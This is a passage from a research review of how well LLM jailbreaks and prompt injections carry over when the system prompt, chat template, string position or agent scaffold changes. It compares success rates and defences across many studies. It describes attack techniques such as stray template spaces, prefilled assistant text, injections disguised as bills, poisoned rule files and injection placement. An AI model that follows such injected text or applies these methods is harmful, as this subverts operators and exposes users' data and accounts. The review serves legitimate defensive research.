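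The default system prompt may be another reason. Llama-2's standard prompt, reproduced in *Unraveling LLM Jailbreaks Through Safety Knowledge Neurons* (2025), tells the model to be safe and to leave out harmful, unethical, dangerous or illegal content. In the notes to their code, Andriushchenko and colleagues warn that FastChat, a library that assembles a model's input, stopped inserting this prompt in a later version. A software update can thus unintentionally change the context of an attack, and anyone who wants to reproduce their results has to install the older version.

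Park and colleagues do not say whether their default state includes the standard prompt. If it does, replacing that prompt with a personality also removed a safety instruction, which accounts for some of the increase. All 20 ordinary prompts they tried on Llama-2-7B gave a higher ASR than the default, as one would expect if the default offered protection that the others lacked. But removing a safety prompt can't explain the differences among those 20, which were larger than the gap between the default and the prompt with the lowest ASR.

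### How closely were the strings fitted to the default prompt?

Park and colleagues repeated LAA's search under each personality prompt on all seven models, and the new strings were no better overall than those found under the default prompt. The ASR never changed by more than 12 points, and the largest change was a decrease, from 54% to 42% on Llama-2-7B under the neuroticism prompt. This suggests that the original search had not fitted its strings closely to the default prompt.

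The two searches returned exactly the same suffix in 79.6% of cases. Two random searches over 25 tokens would be unlikely to end at the same string if both had changed their starting string much. The suffixes probably match because LAA starts from a string that already worked for another request, and many of the searches changed little or nothing.

The experiment provides only limited evidence about optimized strings, because the LAA attacks it used were mostly readable, handwritten text with a lightly tuned ending, and Park and colleagues did not test GCG. A nonsense string fitted to one system prompt over hundreds of rounds of search could well be more fragile. The results do show that an attack can be sensitive to the system prompt even when its author has hardly fitted it to one.

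### Looking for the effect inside the model

If a system prompt can make a model more or less likely to refuse, the model's internal state before it replies should reflect this. Park and colleagues recorded Llama-2-13B's internal state at the last input token for each of the 50 LAA attacks under each of the six prompts, 300 examples in all. They trained a linear classifier, called a probe, to predict from this state whether the attack would succeed. Given one successful and one failed attack, the probe rated the successful one as more likely to succeed about 97% of the time.

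The probe defines an axis in the model's activation space, much like the refusal direction that Arditi and colleagues found. For each system prompt, the researchers averaged the 50 attacks' positions along this axis. These averages correlated strongly with the attack success rate (r = 0.94).

That figure comes from only six prompts and is partly a result of the method. A probe trained to recognize successful attacks will tend to place a prompt with many successes further along the axis, and the training and test examples came from the same six prompts. On the 15 role prompts, which are a harder test, the correlation was 0.61, which accounts for a little over a third of the variation in ASR. It rose to 0.85 when the researchers trained a new probe on the role prompts.

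Park and colleagues suspect that the probe partly learned how each family of prompts is phrased, and they do not claim that movement along the axis makes an attack succeed. Still, the result on new prompts is better than chance, which supports the view that ordinary system prompts shift a model towards or away from refusal before it generates any text.

### Prompts written for safety

Operators also write system prompts to prevent harmful answers. *How Few-shot Demonstrations Affect Prompt-based Defenses Against LLM Jailbreak Attacks* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested two such prompts, each two sentences long. The role prompt describes the model as a safe and harmless assistant that refuses harmful requests politely but firmly. The task prompt defines the model's task as giving safe answers and requires it to refuse anything that could cause harm. The paper combined 520 harmful requests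 with six fixed, handwritten jailbreaks, such as an instruction to play an AI without morals. The table gives the share of unsafe replies.

| Model | No safety prompt | Role prompt | Task prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 24.4% | 1.2% | 6.9% |
| Qwen3-8B, thinking mode | 48.0% | 9.2% | 22.6% |
| Llama-2-7B | 13.5% | 4.5% | 7.3% |
| Pangu-Embedded-7B | 15.7% | 5.1% | 4.0% |
| Qwen-7B-Chat | 21.0% | 5.4% | 3.5% |

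Unlike the personalities, both safety prompts reduced the ASR on every model, and did so again on a second set of requests. Two sentences from the operator can therefore block most attacks that would otherwise work. The effect was smaller when Qwen3-8B reasoned before answering, and more than a fifth of the attacks still succeeded with the task prompt.

Harmless text elsewhere in the context can undo this protection. When Wang and colleagues added three ordinary questions and answers after the task prompt, including one about the capital of France, the ASR on Qwen-7B-Chat rose from 3.5% to 24.7%, which is higher than with no safety prompt. On Qwen3-8B, the same addition reduced the ASR from 6.9% to 2.2%. Wang and colleagues conclude that examples strengthen role prompts and weaken task prompts. The claim about role prompts is doubtful, because adding examples to the role prompt made the models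 slightly less safe, by less than one point, when averaged over all their sets of requests.

These tests do not show how well a safety prompt would hold up against an attacker who can adapt to it. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) reports that stronger adaptive attacks bypass defences against both jailbreaks and prompt injections. But an attacker who can't query the target can't adapt, so the results with fixed attacks are more relevant to that case. If the hidden system prompt contains a safety instruction, an attack string built without one may fail most of the time.

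### A hundred prompts on a newer model

Park and colleagues' models date from 2023 and 2024. *Jailbreak susceptibility prediction and mitigation via the behavioral geometry of models* (Helm, Liu and Yang, 2026) tested a newer model, Google's Gemma-3-4B, with many more prompts. Helm, Liu and Yang had OpenAI's o3-mini write 100 system prompts and sent the same 2,622 test messages under each. The ASR ranged from 22.1% to 79.6% across the system prompts. With so many messages, the sampling error is only about one percentage point, so chance cannot explain the range.

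The absolute rates are less reliable. Helm and colleagues' main scoring rule counts almost any reply without a stock refusal phrase as a success, and the test messages include some harmless requests. A system prompt that led the model to change the subject could raise the measured ASR without making the model more dangerous. The two rates are also the highest and lowest from 100 system prompts, and a typical pair would differ by less. Gemma-3-4B is also a small model, and neither this experiment nor those by Park and colleagues and Wang and colleagues tested different system prompts on a model with more than 13 billion parameters, so the size of the effect on frontier models is still unknown.

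Helm and colleagues also tested whether a defence transfers between system prompts. They placed a single example of an attack followed by a refusal before each message. For each of 21 system prompts, they tried 220 such examples and kept the one that reduced the ASR most. The same example was best for 10 of the 21 and also worked well under the others. Transferred examples did better than randomly chosen ones on 91% of the system prompts tested.

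So text selected by a search under one system prompt can keep its effect under many others, at least when the aim is refusal. Refusal may be an easier aim than compliance, because a string that makes a model refuse more of everything doesn't have to fit its context as closely as one that must produce a particular forbidden answer. In Helm and colleagues' tests on other models, the same kind of example cut the share of harmless requests that the models answered from 73% to 41%.

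## What happens when the chat template, wrapper text or position changes?

A scaffold may put the same user text in a different chat template, between quotation marks, or earlier in the input. Such a change can break an attack string, but it can also weaken the model's refusals if they depend on the original template. A success rate measured in the new format mixes the two effects. To separate them, a researcher has to send the harmful requests in both formats, first without the attack string and then with it unchanged.

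### Refusals outside the expected format

*Single Character Perturbations Break LLM Alignment* followed up an accidental finding that a stray space at the end of Vicuna-7B's template, just before the reply, made the model answer requests it normally refused. The researchers tested the added space on several models, using 100 harmful requests with no attack string. The share of harmful replies rose from 3% to 100% on Vicuna-7B, from 1% to 92% on the original Llama-7B and from 21% to 58% on Mistral-7B. It stayed at 0% on Llama-2-7B and reached only 3% on Llama-3-8B. Larger models were not reliably safer, as the share rose from 0% to 37% on Qwen2-72B. The researchers counted any reply without a stock refusal phrase as harmful, and their manual check of 80 replies agreed with this rule in 74 cases.

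The researchers attribute the effect to tokenization. Tokenizers usually merge a space with the word after it, so a lone space token is rare in training text. When the researchers tokenized a sample of web pages, a number followed the lone space at least 96% of the time with five of the six tokenizers. A model whose input ends with a lone space may therefore start a numbered list, and a reply that starts as a list of steps seldom turns into a refusal. Vicuna, Guanaco and Mistral began at least 82% of their replies with a number when the space was added, and never did so without it. The evidence is less clear for Llama-7B, whose replies began with a space token with or without the added space.

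Llama-2 normally starts its replies with a space, which may be why an extra one did not weaken its refusals. To test this, the researchers fine-tuned Vicuna-7B on 1,000 ordinary examples with a space added in front. The ASR with the stray space fell to 23%, compared with 99% after the same training without the added spaces. Other punctuation marks still bypassed the retrained model's refusals, so the training seems to have extended refusal to one more format without making it independent of format.

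Jiang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *ChatBug*, made larger changes. They sent each model 520 harmful requests in its own template, with no template tokens, in OpenAI's ChatML template, and in Vicuna's simple template. None of these requests contained an attack string. The table gives the share of replies that Llama Guard 2, a model that classifies text as safe or unsafe, judged harmful.

| Model | Own template | No template tokens | ChatML | Vicuna's template |
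|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | 3.7% | 40.4% | 37.9% | (its own) |
| Mistral-7B | 22.9% | 55.6% | 9.0% | 4.6% |
| Llama-2-7B | 0.0% | 12.7% | 3.3% | 0.0% |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.0% | 50.0% | 0.2% | 1.5% |

Removing the tokens weakened refusal on all four models. Using another model's template had little effect on the two Llama models and made Mistral refuse more. Refusal may depend less on the exact markers than on whether the input still looks like a conversation in which an assistant is about to answer. But ChatML weakened Vicuna's refusal almost as much as having no template did, and Vicuna's template raised the rate on GPT-3.5 from 6.3% to 77.7%.

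Most scaffolds use some chat template, so the two right-hand columns are closer to the conditions for an attack string in practice. The second column applies when an operator accidentally sends raw text to the model.

Jiang and colleagues also tested fixes on Vicuna. A system prompt that reminded the model to be responsible cut the share of harmful responses from 40.4% to 16.3% without template tokens, and from 37.9% to 2.7% with ChatML. Fine-tuning on examples of the attacks for 20 epochs brought both rates to zero, but the model's score on a general conversation test fell from 6.28 to 6.02. After five epochs, the ChatML rate was still 33.3%.

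### Newer models

All these models date from 2024 or earlier. Li, Zhen and colleagues (2026), in *What Matters For Safety Alignment?*, tested 32 open models, the latest from December 2025. For each harmful request, they had a language model write a short text that reads like the start of an AI's reasoning towards an answer. They kept the chat template and put this text either at the end of the user's message or immediately after the markers that open the assistant's turn.

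Only a few template tokens separate the two positions. The text raised the ASR by 2.8 to 5.0 percentage points at the end of the user's message, and by 34.6 to 41.4 points after the markers that open the assistant's turn. In the most extreme case, Seed-OSS-36B, text in the assistant's turn raised the ASR from 0.6% to 96.5%. So recent models have become fairly resistant to this kind of text in the user's turn, but many of them still continue from the same words as if they had generated them when the words appear in the assistant's turn. An ordinary user can't put text there unless the interface allows prefilling or raw text completion.

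Training can also affect refusal in one format more than another. In *Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment*, Budathoki, Dhakal and colleagues (2026) used a larger model as the teacher to train three small models on harmless instructions, once in the chat template and once in plain text. They then tested every model in the chat template. On one set of harmful requests, Gemma-2-2B's ASR rose from 16.0% to 51.4% after training in the chat template, but only to 19.2% after training in plain text. The gaps for the Llama and Qwen models were smaller but in the same direction. This suggests that a model's refusals in one format can survive training in another, though the evidence is indirect because the weights changed as well.

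### Attack strings without the template

Jiang and colleagues come closest to measuring both effects together. They ran three jailbreaks on Llama-2-7B with the normal chat template and again without the template's tokens. The three included GPTFuzzer, which mutates handwritten jailbreaks, and ArtPrompt, which replaces sensitive words with pictures of their letters made from typed characters.

| Attack on Llama-2-7B | Normal template | No template tokens | Expected if the effects were independent |
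|---|---|---|---|
| No attack string | 0.0% | 12.7% | – |
| GCG | 32.9% | 51.2% | 41% |
| GPTFuzzer | 7.3% | 83.3% | 19% |
| ArtPrompt | 5.8% | 94.0% | 18% |

The last column shows the success rate expected if removing the template tokens and running the attack worked independently. For example, removing the tokens defeats refusal on 12.7% of requests and GCG defeats it on 32.9%, so at least one of them should work on about 41%. With the tokens removed, all three attacks exceeded their expected rates, and the two that don't use gradients did so by a wide margin. Removing the template seems to make Llama-2 more vulnerable to attacks it would otherwise resist.

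GCG gained least, as would be expected if its suffixes became somewhat less effective when the template tokens they act on were removed. This explanation applies only if Jiang and colleagues reused the original suffixes. If they reran GCG without the template, the result is evidence of weaker refusals, not of how well a finished suffix transfers.

### Moving the string

The position of the string can change even when the template stays the same. A user who attempts a jailbreak chooses where to put the string in their own message, but an attacker who hides a prompt injection in a web page or email doesn't control where that page or email appears in the prompt. The scaffold determines that, along with the text that comes before and after it.

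Eddoubi, Abdullahi and Hassan (2026), in *Beyond Suffixes*, ran GCG on five models with 100 harmful requests, once with the string before the request and once with it after. They then tested each optimized string in both positions. In the "either" columns, a request counts as a success if the string worked in at least one position.

| Model | Prefix strings, tested as prefixes | Prefix strings, either position | Suffix strings, tested as suffixes | Suffix strings, either position |
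|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-7B | 10% | 15% | 11% | 12% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 60% | 61% | 45% | 46% |
| Mistral-7B | 71% | 80% | 94% | 94% |
| Llama-2-7B | 35% | 36% | 40% | 41% |
| Vicuna-7B | 83% | 99% | 91% | 97% |

Neither starting position is best for every model. Moving the string sometimes made a failed attack succeed, most often with Vicuna's prefix strings, where it added 16 successes out of 100 requests. But Eddoubi and colleagues do not report the ASR for the new position alone, so it is unclear how often moving the string makes a successful attack fail. For Vicuna's prefix strings, the ASR at the new position could be anywhere from 16% to 99%.

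Their attention measurements also complicate the account in which suffixes take over the last template tokens. In successful prefix attacks on Llama-2, attention in most layers stayed mainly on the harmful request. Prefixes may therefore work differently from suffixes, and a template change could affect them differently too.

In *SlotGCG*, Jeong, Jeong and colleagues (2026) inserted five tokens at every possible position in each of 50 harmful requests, ran 100 rounds of GCG against Llama-2-7B for each position, and compared the final losses. The best position varied between requests and was never the end, where GCG strings usually go. This suggests that the end is not an especially favourable position, but it is only weak evidence that the end is worse than average. A 15-token request, for example, has 16 possible positions, so the end would win only about three times in 50 by chance. Their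 full method spreads the tokens over several promising positions, and it raised the ASR by an average of 14% over ordinary GCG-based attacks. The resulting string is tied to the wording of one request, so it has no obvious equivalent elsewhere.

The missing figures for moved strings come from a different task. In *Syntax- and Compilation-Preserving Evasion of LLM Vulnerability Detectors*, Sun, Oprea and Wong (2026) attacked models that label C and C++ functions as vulnerable or benign. Companies use such detectors to check new code automatically before accepting it. Sun and colleagues used GCG to find strings that make the detector label vulnerable code as benign, and hid them in places that do not affect how the program runs, such as comments. They normally put the comment before the function, but they also tried the middle and the end. An attack succeeded if the detector gave a benign label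 to a vulnerable function it had correctly flagged before.

| Model | Comment before the function | In the middle | After the function |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 91.5% | 69.4% | 84.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 42.0% | 22.9% | 74.9% |
| CodeAstra | 63.1% | 45.3% | 85.2% |

Moving the comment to the middle lowered the success rate by 18 to 22 percentage points on all three models. Moving it to the end raised the rate considerably on two of them, so the standard position was not the most effective one for those models. The end may work better because it is closest to where the model starts its answer.

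The text immediately around the string affected the success rate more than the string's position did. Sun and colleagues also hid strings in macros, which are named shorthands in C. When they moved the string from the macro's name to its definition, the success rate fell from 85.8% to 55.4% on Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, from 65.5% to 38.3% on Llama-3.1-8B, and from 98.9% to 30.8% on CodeAstra.

### A new prompt around a code detector

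Changing the instructions weakened the attack much less. Sun and colleagues had optimized their strings under a prompt that required an answer in a fixed data format, with a label and the name of the vulnerable variable. They then replaced that prompt with a plain question asking whether the code was vulnerable, and left the strings unchanged. Strings in a disabled block of code succeeded 99.73% of the time, and those in comments 97.23%.

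These are the highest figures for an unseen prompt among the experiments so far, and they look very different from the swings that Park and colleagues found when they changed system prompts. There are good reasons why this task should be easier to carry over. The search maximizes

J = log P(benign | code with string) − log P(vulnerable | code with string)

and the attack works whenever J is above zero. Suppose a string achieves a J of 5 under the original prompt, which gives "benign" a probability of about 99% if those are the only two answers. If a new prompt takes away 3, the probability falls to 88%, and a model that picks the likelier label still says "benign". A jailbreak has to keep a whole opening probable, token after token, and then a long harmful answer. The detector also has no training to refuse the answer "benign", which is a perfectly normal thing for it to say.

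Sun and colleagues also gave the strings an advantage by optimizing each one on ten different functions at once, which discourages the search from relying on the details of any single input. Each string sits inside the code, so the text immediately around it stayed the same when the instructions changed. The macro experiment did change that text, and the success rate fell sharply.

The two percentages also need some caution because Sun and colleagues do not name the model they used for this test, and they chose their best-performing attacks for it. The plain question may also make a detector less inclined to call any code vulnerable. If they counted the functions that the model had flagged under the original prompt, some of the apparent successes could come from the new question alone, a problem that also arises with refusals. The strings probably still made a real difference, though. In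 a separate test under the original prompt, random tokens in a comment succeeded 13.2% of the time, compared with 91.5% for the optimized string.

### Changing the wrapper on purpose

If a new wrapper can break an attack, a defender might change the wrapper for every request. Wang, Nagaraja and colleagues (2025), in *To Protect the LLM Agent Against the Prompt Injection Attack*, built a defence on this idea and called it polymorphic prompt assembling. Many agents mark the user's text with fixed symbols, such as curly brackets, and tell the model to ignore any instructions between them. An attacker who knows the symbols can write a closing bracket and continue as if speaking from outside. The polymorphic version works as follows:

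1. Keep a list of separator pairs, each with an opening and a closing marker.
2. Draw one pair at random for each request and put the user's text between the two markers.
3. Insert the same pair into the system prompt, which says that the user's text lies between them and that the model should ignore instructions there.

Wang and colleagues started with 100 handwritten pairs of markers and tested them against variants of their 20 strongest attacks. They kept the 20 best pairs and had a language model produce variations over several rounds, ending with a list of 84 pairs. Long markers made of repeated ordinary symbols, with explicit words such as "begin", worked best. With emoji markers, the breach rate never fell below 10%.

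They estimate the risk from an attacker who knows the whole list as

P = 1/n + ((n − 1)/n) × p

where n is the number of pairs and p is the average chance that an attack succeeds although its author guessed the wrong pair. With 100 pairs and p at 5%, the total is 5.95%. Only one percentage point of that comes from lucky guesses. The rest comes from attacks that get through without knowing the separator, and adding more pairs to the list does nothing to stop those.

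The main test of the defence used 1,200 injections of 12 known types against an agent that summarizes text, with five attempts each. The attack success rate was highest on Llama-3.3-70B, at 8.17%, followed by DeepSeek-V3 at 4.28%, and was below 2% on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Role-play attacks still succeeded 33.4% of the time on the Llama model. The defence adds about 0.06 milliseconds per request.

It is unclear how much of this protection comes from the randomness. When Wang and colleagues tested the 84 pairs one at a time, the strongest attacks got past them no more than 5% of the time on average, so a single well-chosen pair might do nearly as well against attacks that ignore the separators. The wording around the separators also had a large effect. On GPT-3.5, two system prompts with the same list of pairs and the same basic rule had very different ASRs: 21.2% when the prompt plainly stated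 where the user's text began and ended, and 94.6% when it used a terse, alarm-style warning about a "valid input zone".

*Strengthening Polymorphic Prompt Assembling* (Dorzhiev and Liu, 2026) generates a new pair of separators for every request from the time, a session number and a random value, so a separator that leaks in one reply is useless in the next. On Llama-3.3-70B, one newer injection, which disguises its words with digits and claims urgency, succeeded in 88 of 100 attempts against the fixed list and 38 of 100 against fresh separators. The success rate of another, which splits its instruction into pieces, fell from 87% to 13%, with 30 attempts in each condition. On DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the first injection's success rate fell from 45% to 38%, a difference that could easily be chance.

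Much of the improvement may come from how the new separator pairs looked. Unlike the old pairs, they had long strings of random characters between explicit "begin" and "end" labels. Dorzhiev and Liu attribute the improvement to unpredictability, but this doesn't fit their results well. Their injections were fixed texts, and the one that fell from 88% to 38% never got the model to reveal a separator. Repeated separators should not have helped that injection, because it made no use of them.

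### Attackers who adapt

An attacker could respond to a randomized wrapper by optimizing against the randomness. The formula above assumes that each input contains one guess, but an attacker with the published list could put many closing markers into the same text. A search program could also score each candidate string under a sample of separators and keep the string with the best average score. This would raise p, which Wang and colleagues measured only with existing attacks and their variants. They leave adaptive attacks to future work.

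Results from other defences suggest that p could rise a good deal. DZone, a website for software developers, reports that Nasr and colleagues tested adaptive attacks on twelve defences and bypassed all of them, most more than 90% of the time.

Random changes to the input can fail to stop an attack even when the attacker has not prepared for them. Sun and colleagues tested a defence that makes five copies of the code, randomly renames up to two variables in each, and takes a majority vote among the detector's answers. They used attack strings that serve as variable names and did not optimize them again for this test. The attack's success rate fell from 43.5% to 34.6% on Llama-3.1-8B, from 85.4% to 82.7% on CodeAstra and from 16.3% to 14.6% on StarCoder2-15B.

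The attacker did get to respond to a different defence, in which Llama-3.1-8B was fine-tuned on examples of all the attacks. When GCG was run again on the new model, the success rate of strings in comments fell from 42.0% to 0.2%, but that of strings used as variable names rose from 43.5% to 89.6%. At least one of the five kinds of attack still worked on 96.1% of the functions that the model detected, compared with 99.9% before fine-tuning.

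An attacker who has the model's weights but can't query the agent or find out how its prompt varies can't adapt in this way and has to use a fixed text. On Llama-3.3-70B with the original list of separators, the success rate of fixed texts ranged from 8.17%, the average for older injections, to 88% for a single newer one.

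## Do optimized attacks carry over between agent tasks, tools and scaffolds?

An agent surrounds an attack string with tool descriptions, tool results and a growing history, so the context differs between tasks and changes during each task. A string hidden in an email or web page usually reaches the model inside a tool result, in a data format such as JSON or among HTML tags. This formatting can change the string's characters and token boundaries. Hofer and colleagues therefore allowed only printable ASCII characters in their GCG strings, in addition to the usual check for unstable tokens.

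To succeed, the attack also has to make the agent call the right tool with the right arguments, such as the attacker's account number, rather than just agree to the request. The string doesn't have to explain how the tools work, however, because the scaffold has already put their definitions in the context. Hofer and colleagues suggest this is partly why some injections work across tasks.

### New tasks and new tools

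AgentDojo offers more than 900 combinations of a user's task and an attacker's goal. For example, the user may ask for a summary of unread emails while the attacker injects an instruction to send calendar entries to an outsider. Hofer and colleagues paired five user tasks with four attacker goals within each of AgentDojo's four suites (workspace, banking, travel and Slack), for 80 pairs in total.

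The single-task attack optimizes a string for one of these pairs. The universal attack searches for one prefix and one suffix that can be placed around any attacker's goal and work well on average over 18 training pairs. Those pairs came from the workspace, banking and Slack suites, so the universal strings were optimized without the travel suite's tools or data.

GCG optimized 15 tokens on each side of the goal for 800 rounds. In TAP, GPT-5 wrote the injections and GPT-5-mini judged them. The researchers ran every search four times and tested each injection six times. GPT-5's weights are not public, so they could not run GCG on it and instead sent it strings optimized on open models.

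| Attack | ASR on Qwen3-4B | ASR on GPT-5 | Time per search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single-task GCG | 23.0% | under 1% (transferred) | 1.5 hours |
| Universal GCG | 24.1% | under 1% (transferred) | 21.9 hours |
| Single-task TAP | 44.6% | 4.5% | 0.6 hours |
| Universal TAP | 45.2% | 4.7% | 2.4 hours |

The universal strings did as well as those tailored to a single task, although at most 18 of the 80 test pairs were in their training set. On GPT-5, at least one of universal TAP's four attempts succeeded on 30% of pairs, compared with about 14% for single-task TAP. The main drawback of the universal attacks was the computing time they required, especially for GCG, which had to run through all 18 training pairs.

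Universal TAP succeeded about 21% of the time on the travel suite, averaged over the two models. It never succeeded there on GPT-5, so if the two models count equally, its rate on Qwen3-4B was roughly 42%, close to its overall rate on that model. A plain instruction almost never worked in the travel suite, so TAP's success there came from the text around the instruction. Universal GCG lost more of its effect on unfamiliar tasks, which Hofer and colleagues attribute to overfitting.

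They also interpret the 0% on GPT-5 in the travel suite as overfitting to the three training suites. Within those suites, the strings worked at least as well on new combinations of tasks as on familiar ones. However, the attacks rarely succeeded on GPT-5 even outside travel. The overall ASR was 4.7%, which implies about 6% in the other suites, and GPT-5 may simply be harder to attack in travel.

GCG strings from Qwen3-4B mostly failed outside the Qwen family, though the universal ones worked 7.7% of the time on Gemini 2.5 Flash.

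These experiments varied the user's task, the attacker's goal, the tools and the data, but kept the scaffold nearly the same. All four suites run in AgentDojo's own loop, which presents tool results the same way each time. The results are therefore stronger evidence about an agent given a new task in the same software than about the same model in another developer's software.

### Changing the scaffold itself

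Few experiments keep the model and the injection fixed and change only the scaffold. The closest one with an optimized attack is in *Package Hallucination Attacks on Coding Agents through Prompt Injection in Rule Files*, where Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) hid text in rule files. These files contain standing instructions for an agent, and users often download them from strangers. The hidden text makes the agent import a software package that the attacker controls instead of a common one.

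The search method, PackHallu, has a language model criticize and rewrite each version of the text, and keeps the versions that score best. Because running a full coding agent for every candidate would be too expensive, the search prompts a model to simulate an agent's steps in a single response, then checks whether the malicious package's name appears often enough.

The researchers then tested the finished text in OpenHands, a real coding framework, with five models. The agents imported the malicious package in 79.3% of the tasks, averaged over five packages. If the search relied on the simulation throughout, the attack transferred from one scaffold to another, although Wang and colleagues describe the two agents as sharing a framework. The search used only one package, NumPy, and the researchers substituted the other package names afterwards. NumPy had the lowest success rate of the five,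 at 70.0%, so the text had not overfitted to it.

Wang and colleagues tested eight frameworks, including Claude Code and Cursor. They report that the attacks still worked when the victim agent used both a different framework and a different model from the agent used in the search. Rule files make this transfer easier because every framework loads them as guidance for the agent. An attacker who can only edit a web page doesn't have that advantage.

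*EVOMAL* (2026) controls the comparison more strictly. It gave agents in three frameworks (mini-SWE-agent, OpenHands and Claude Code) the same 153 coding tasks and the same eight malicious skills, which are reusable instructions that an agent can look up. The attack still worked when the framework changed. One model needed a 50-turn limit to finish its work in Claude Code, so a framework with a lower limit could have stopped the attack for a reason unrelated to its wording.

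In *ClawSafety*, Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared three personal-assistant scaffolds, all running Claude Sonnet 4.6. They refined their injections by hand and placed each one in a skill file, an email or a web page.

| Scaffold | Skill file | Email | Web page | Overall ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenClaw | 55.0% | 45.0% | 20.0% | 40.0% |
| Nanobot | 50.0% | 62.5% | 33.3% | 48.6% |
| NemoClaw | 58.3% | 58.3% | 20.8% | 45.8% |

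Wei and colleagues plausibly conclude that safety depends on the model and the framework together, but these numbers support that only weakly. OpenClaw's figures cover 120 cases, while the percentages for the other two scaffolds are consistent with 72 cases each. With so few cases, chance could easily produce a gap of 8.6 points, and the change in ranking between skill files and emails on Nanobot would reflect a difference of three cases out of 24. NemoClaw is also a protected environment for running OpenClaw, so those two scaffolds are not very different.

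A scaffold can change a model's behaviour even when nobody is attacking it. *The Harness Is the Model* (2026) tested whether four models followed a bank's conduct rules in five scaffolds, with 156 cases for each combination. One Qwen model handled 93.6% of cases correctly when the scaffold included a reviewer, and 82.1% when it had to search for the policy. It ranked first of the four models in one of these scaffolds and last in the other. A DeepSeek model showed no significant difference between scaffolds. The evidence that the scaffold's effect varies between models was only suggestive (p = 0.07), but the pattern resembles what Park and colleagues found when they changed system prompts.

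Apparently, no one has published a test of whether a GCG string still works when the agent scaffold changes but the model stays the same. The evidence that attacks still work in a new scaffold comes from attacks written in readable text, mostly in files that the agent treats as instructions.

### Where in the input the string lands

Two scaffolds can give a model the same attack string in different places. Guo, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Where You Inject Matters*, tested the effect of location by moving an identical injection around three test environments with 36 possible locations. They counted only runs in which the agent read the injection. The table gives the ASR for four of the seven attacker goals in the coding environment, with an agent built on GPT-5.4.

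| Location of the text | List all files | Write code with a database flaw | Copy the account file | Delete the account file |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| End of the user's prompt | 100% | 100% | 100% | 66% |
| Tool description | 100% | 97% | 100% | 67% |
| README file | 86% | 79% | 17% | 0% |
| TODO file | 61% | 59% | 0% | 0% |
| Code file | 19% | 11% | 2% | 0% |
| Data file | 30% | 28% | 5% | 0% |

The same text, sent to the same model, can succeed two thirds of the time in one location and never in another. Guo and colleagues call this a trust region effect, though they measured only the agent's behaviour, not trust inside the model. README and TODO files outperformed code and data files by a factor of 2.6 on average, but this advantage came mostly from the first two goals in the table. For another goal, writing a biased selection function, code files worked better than README files.

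Position within a document mattered less. With GPT-4o in the tool-use environment, the ASR was 39.5% at the start, 40.1% in the middle and 51.2% at the end. In the coding environment, GPT-5.4's rates at the three positions differed by no more than two points.

The attack also fails if the agent doesn't read the file. Gemini 3.1 Pro opened the README and TODO files in fewer than 5% of its runs, compared with 77–88% for code and data files. An attack placed in the best location for GPT-5.4 would therefore usually have failed against Gemini. An attacker who doesn't know the scaffold has to guess both what the agent will read and how much weight it will give the text.

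Guesses about where to place an injection can still be better than chance. Guo and colleagues ranked types of location by their average success on training tasks and applied the ranking to new tasks in the same environment. For a fixed injection against GPT-4o, this raised the ASR from 38.8% at random locations to 77.1%. The gain was smaller, from 25.6% to 34.7%, when the attacker's goals were new rather than the tasks. When the researchers asked GPT-5.4 to pick locations, it did not reliably choose better ones than the ranking did.

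Injections succeeded less often in longer tasks, with an ASR on GPT-5.4 of 23.8% for single coding tasks and 10.7% when the agent had four or five tasks to complete. GPT-5.4 ignored 66.8% of the injections it read but did not carry out, and explicitly rejected the other 33.2%. This suggests that injections often fail because the rest of the context has more influence on the agent's next step.

The choice of model affected success rates more than most changes of location did. Across the three environments, the fixed injection succeeded at most 0.6% of the time on GPT-5.6 and 2.6% on Claude Opus 5, but between 19.3% and 67.0% on Gemini 3.1 Pro. The low rates are for one fixed text, and an optimized one may do better. Guo and colleagues trained an attacker model against GPT-4o, then used it on GPT-5.4, where it succeeded in 33.3% of 30 test cases. Three standard injection templates never succeeded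 in those cases, even when placed in the same locations. But the attacker model wrote a new injection for each case, and the successful example repeated the user's own task, so this method requires knowing what the user asked for.

### One injection for unknown requests

An attacker who plants text in a hotel review or a bill usually doesn't know who will ask an agent to read it, or why. *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) builds a benchmark around this situation. The attacker has to write one injection for all the requests that lead an agent to the same document, without knowing the requests or which defence the agent uses. The attacker learns only how many times the injection worked. Someone redirecting payments, for instance, can count the payments that arrive.

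The search works as follows:

1. Test some existing injections on the agent and rank them by their number of successes.
2. Have a language model, Gemini 3.1 Pro in the main experiments, study the ranking and suggest why some texts worked and others failed.
3. Have it write one new injection that improves on or combines earlier ones.
4. Test the new text, add it to the ranking, and repeat for six rounds.

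On an agent built on GPT-4o-mini, this defeated several defences that had looked strong. PIGuard, a filter that removes sentences it classifies as injections, had stopped every copy of AgentDojo's standard handwritten injection, but the new injections succeeded against it 28.0% of the time. One successful injection was written as part of a bill, with an account number and a notice that the payment details had changed. PIGuard left it in place because no sentence in it looked like an instruction to an AI.

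Attack success also varied with how much the user's request left open. Ma and colleagues sorted requests into three types: those that specify everything, those that leave details to a document, such as the amount of a bill, and those that leave the action itself open, such as "do everything on my to-do list". Against PIGuard, the new injections succeeded in 17.3% of the fully specified cases and 54.2% of the open-action cases, though the second figure comes from only 24 cases based on four user tasks. The pattern also appeared in two of three suites from another benchmark.

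Some scaffolds limit what an injection can do even if the model follows it. Progent, for example, derives a set of permitted tool calls from the user's request and blocks the rest. Against Progent and two other defences that constrain the agent's actions, the attack success rate stayed at or below 11% for every type of request, whatever the wording. An attacker who knew only the model could not predict these low rates.

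AutoDojo's attacker gets feedback from the live agent in every round, which is still an important advantage over someone with a single attempt. Ma and colleagues also appear to measure success on the same requests that supply this feedback, so the benchmark doesn't test how well an injection works on requests that weren't used in the search. Generality also lowered the ASR in the travel suite. Against PIGuard, it was 8.6% when the attacker received one total count for all requests and 15.7% when it received separate feedback on each.

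### Does readable text carry over better than token noise?

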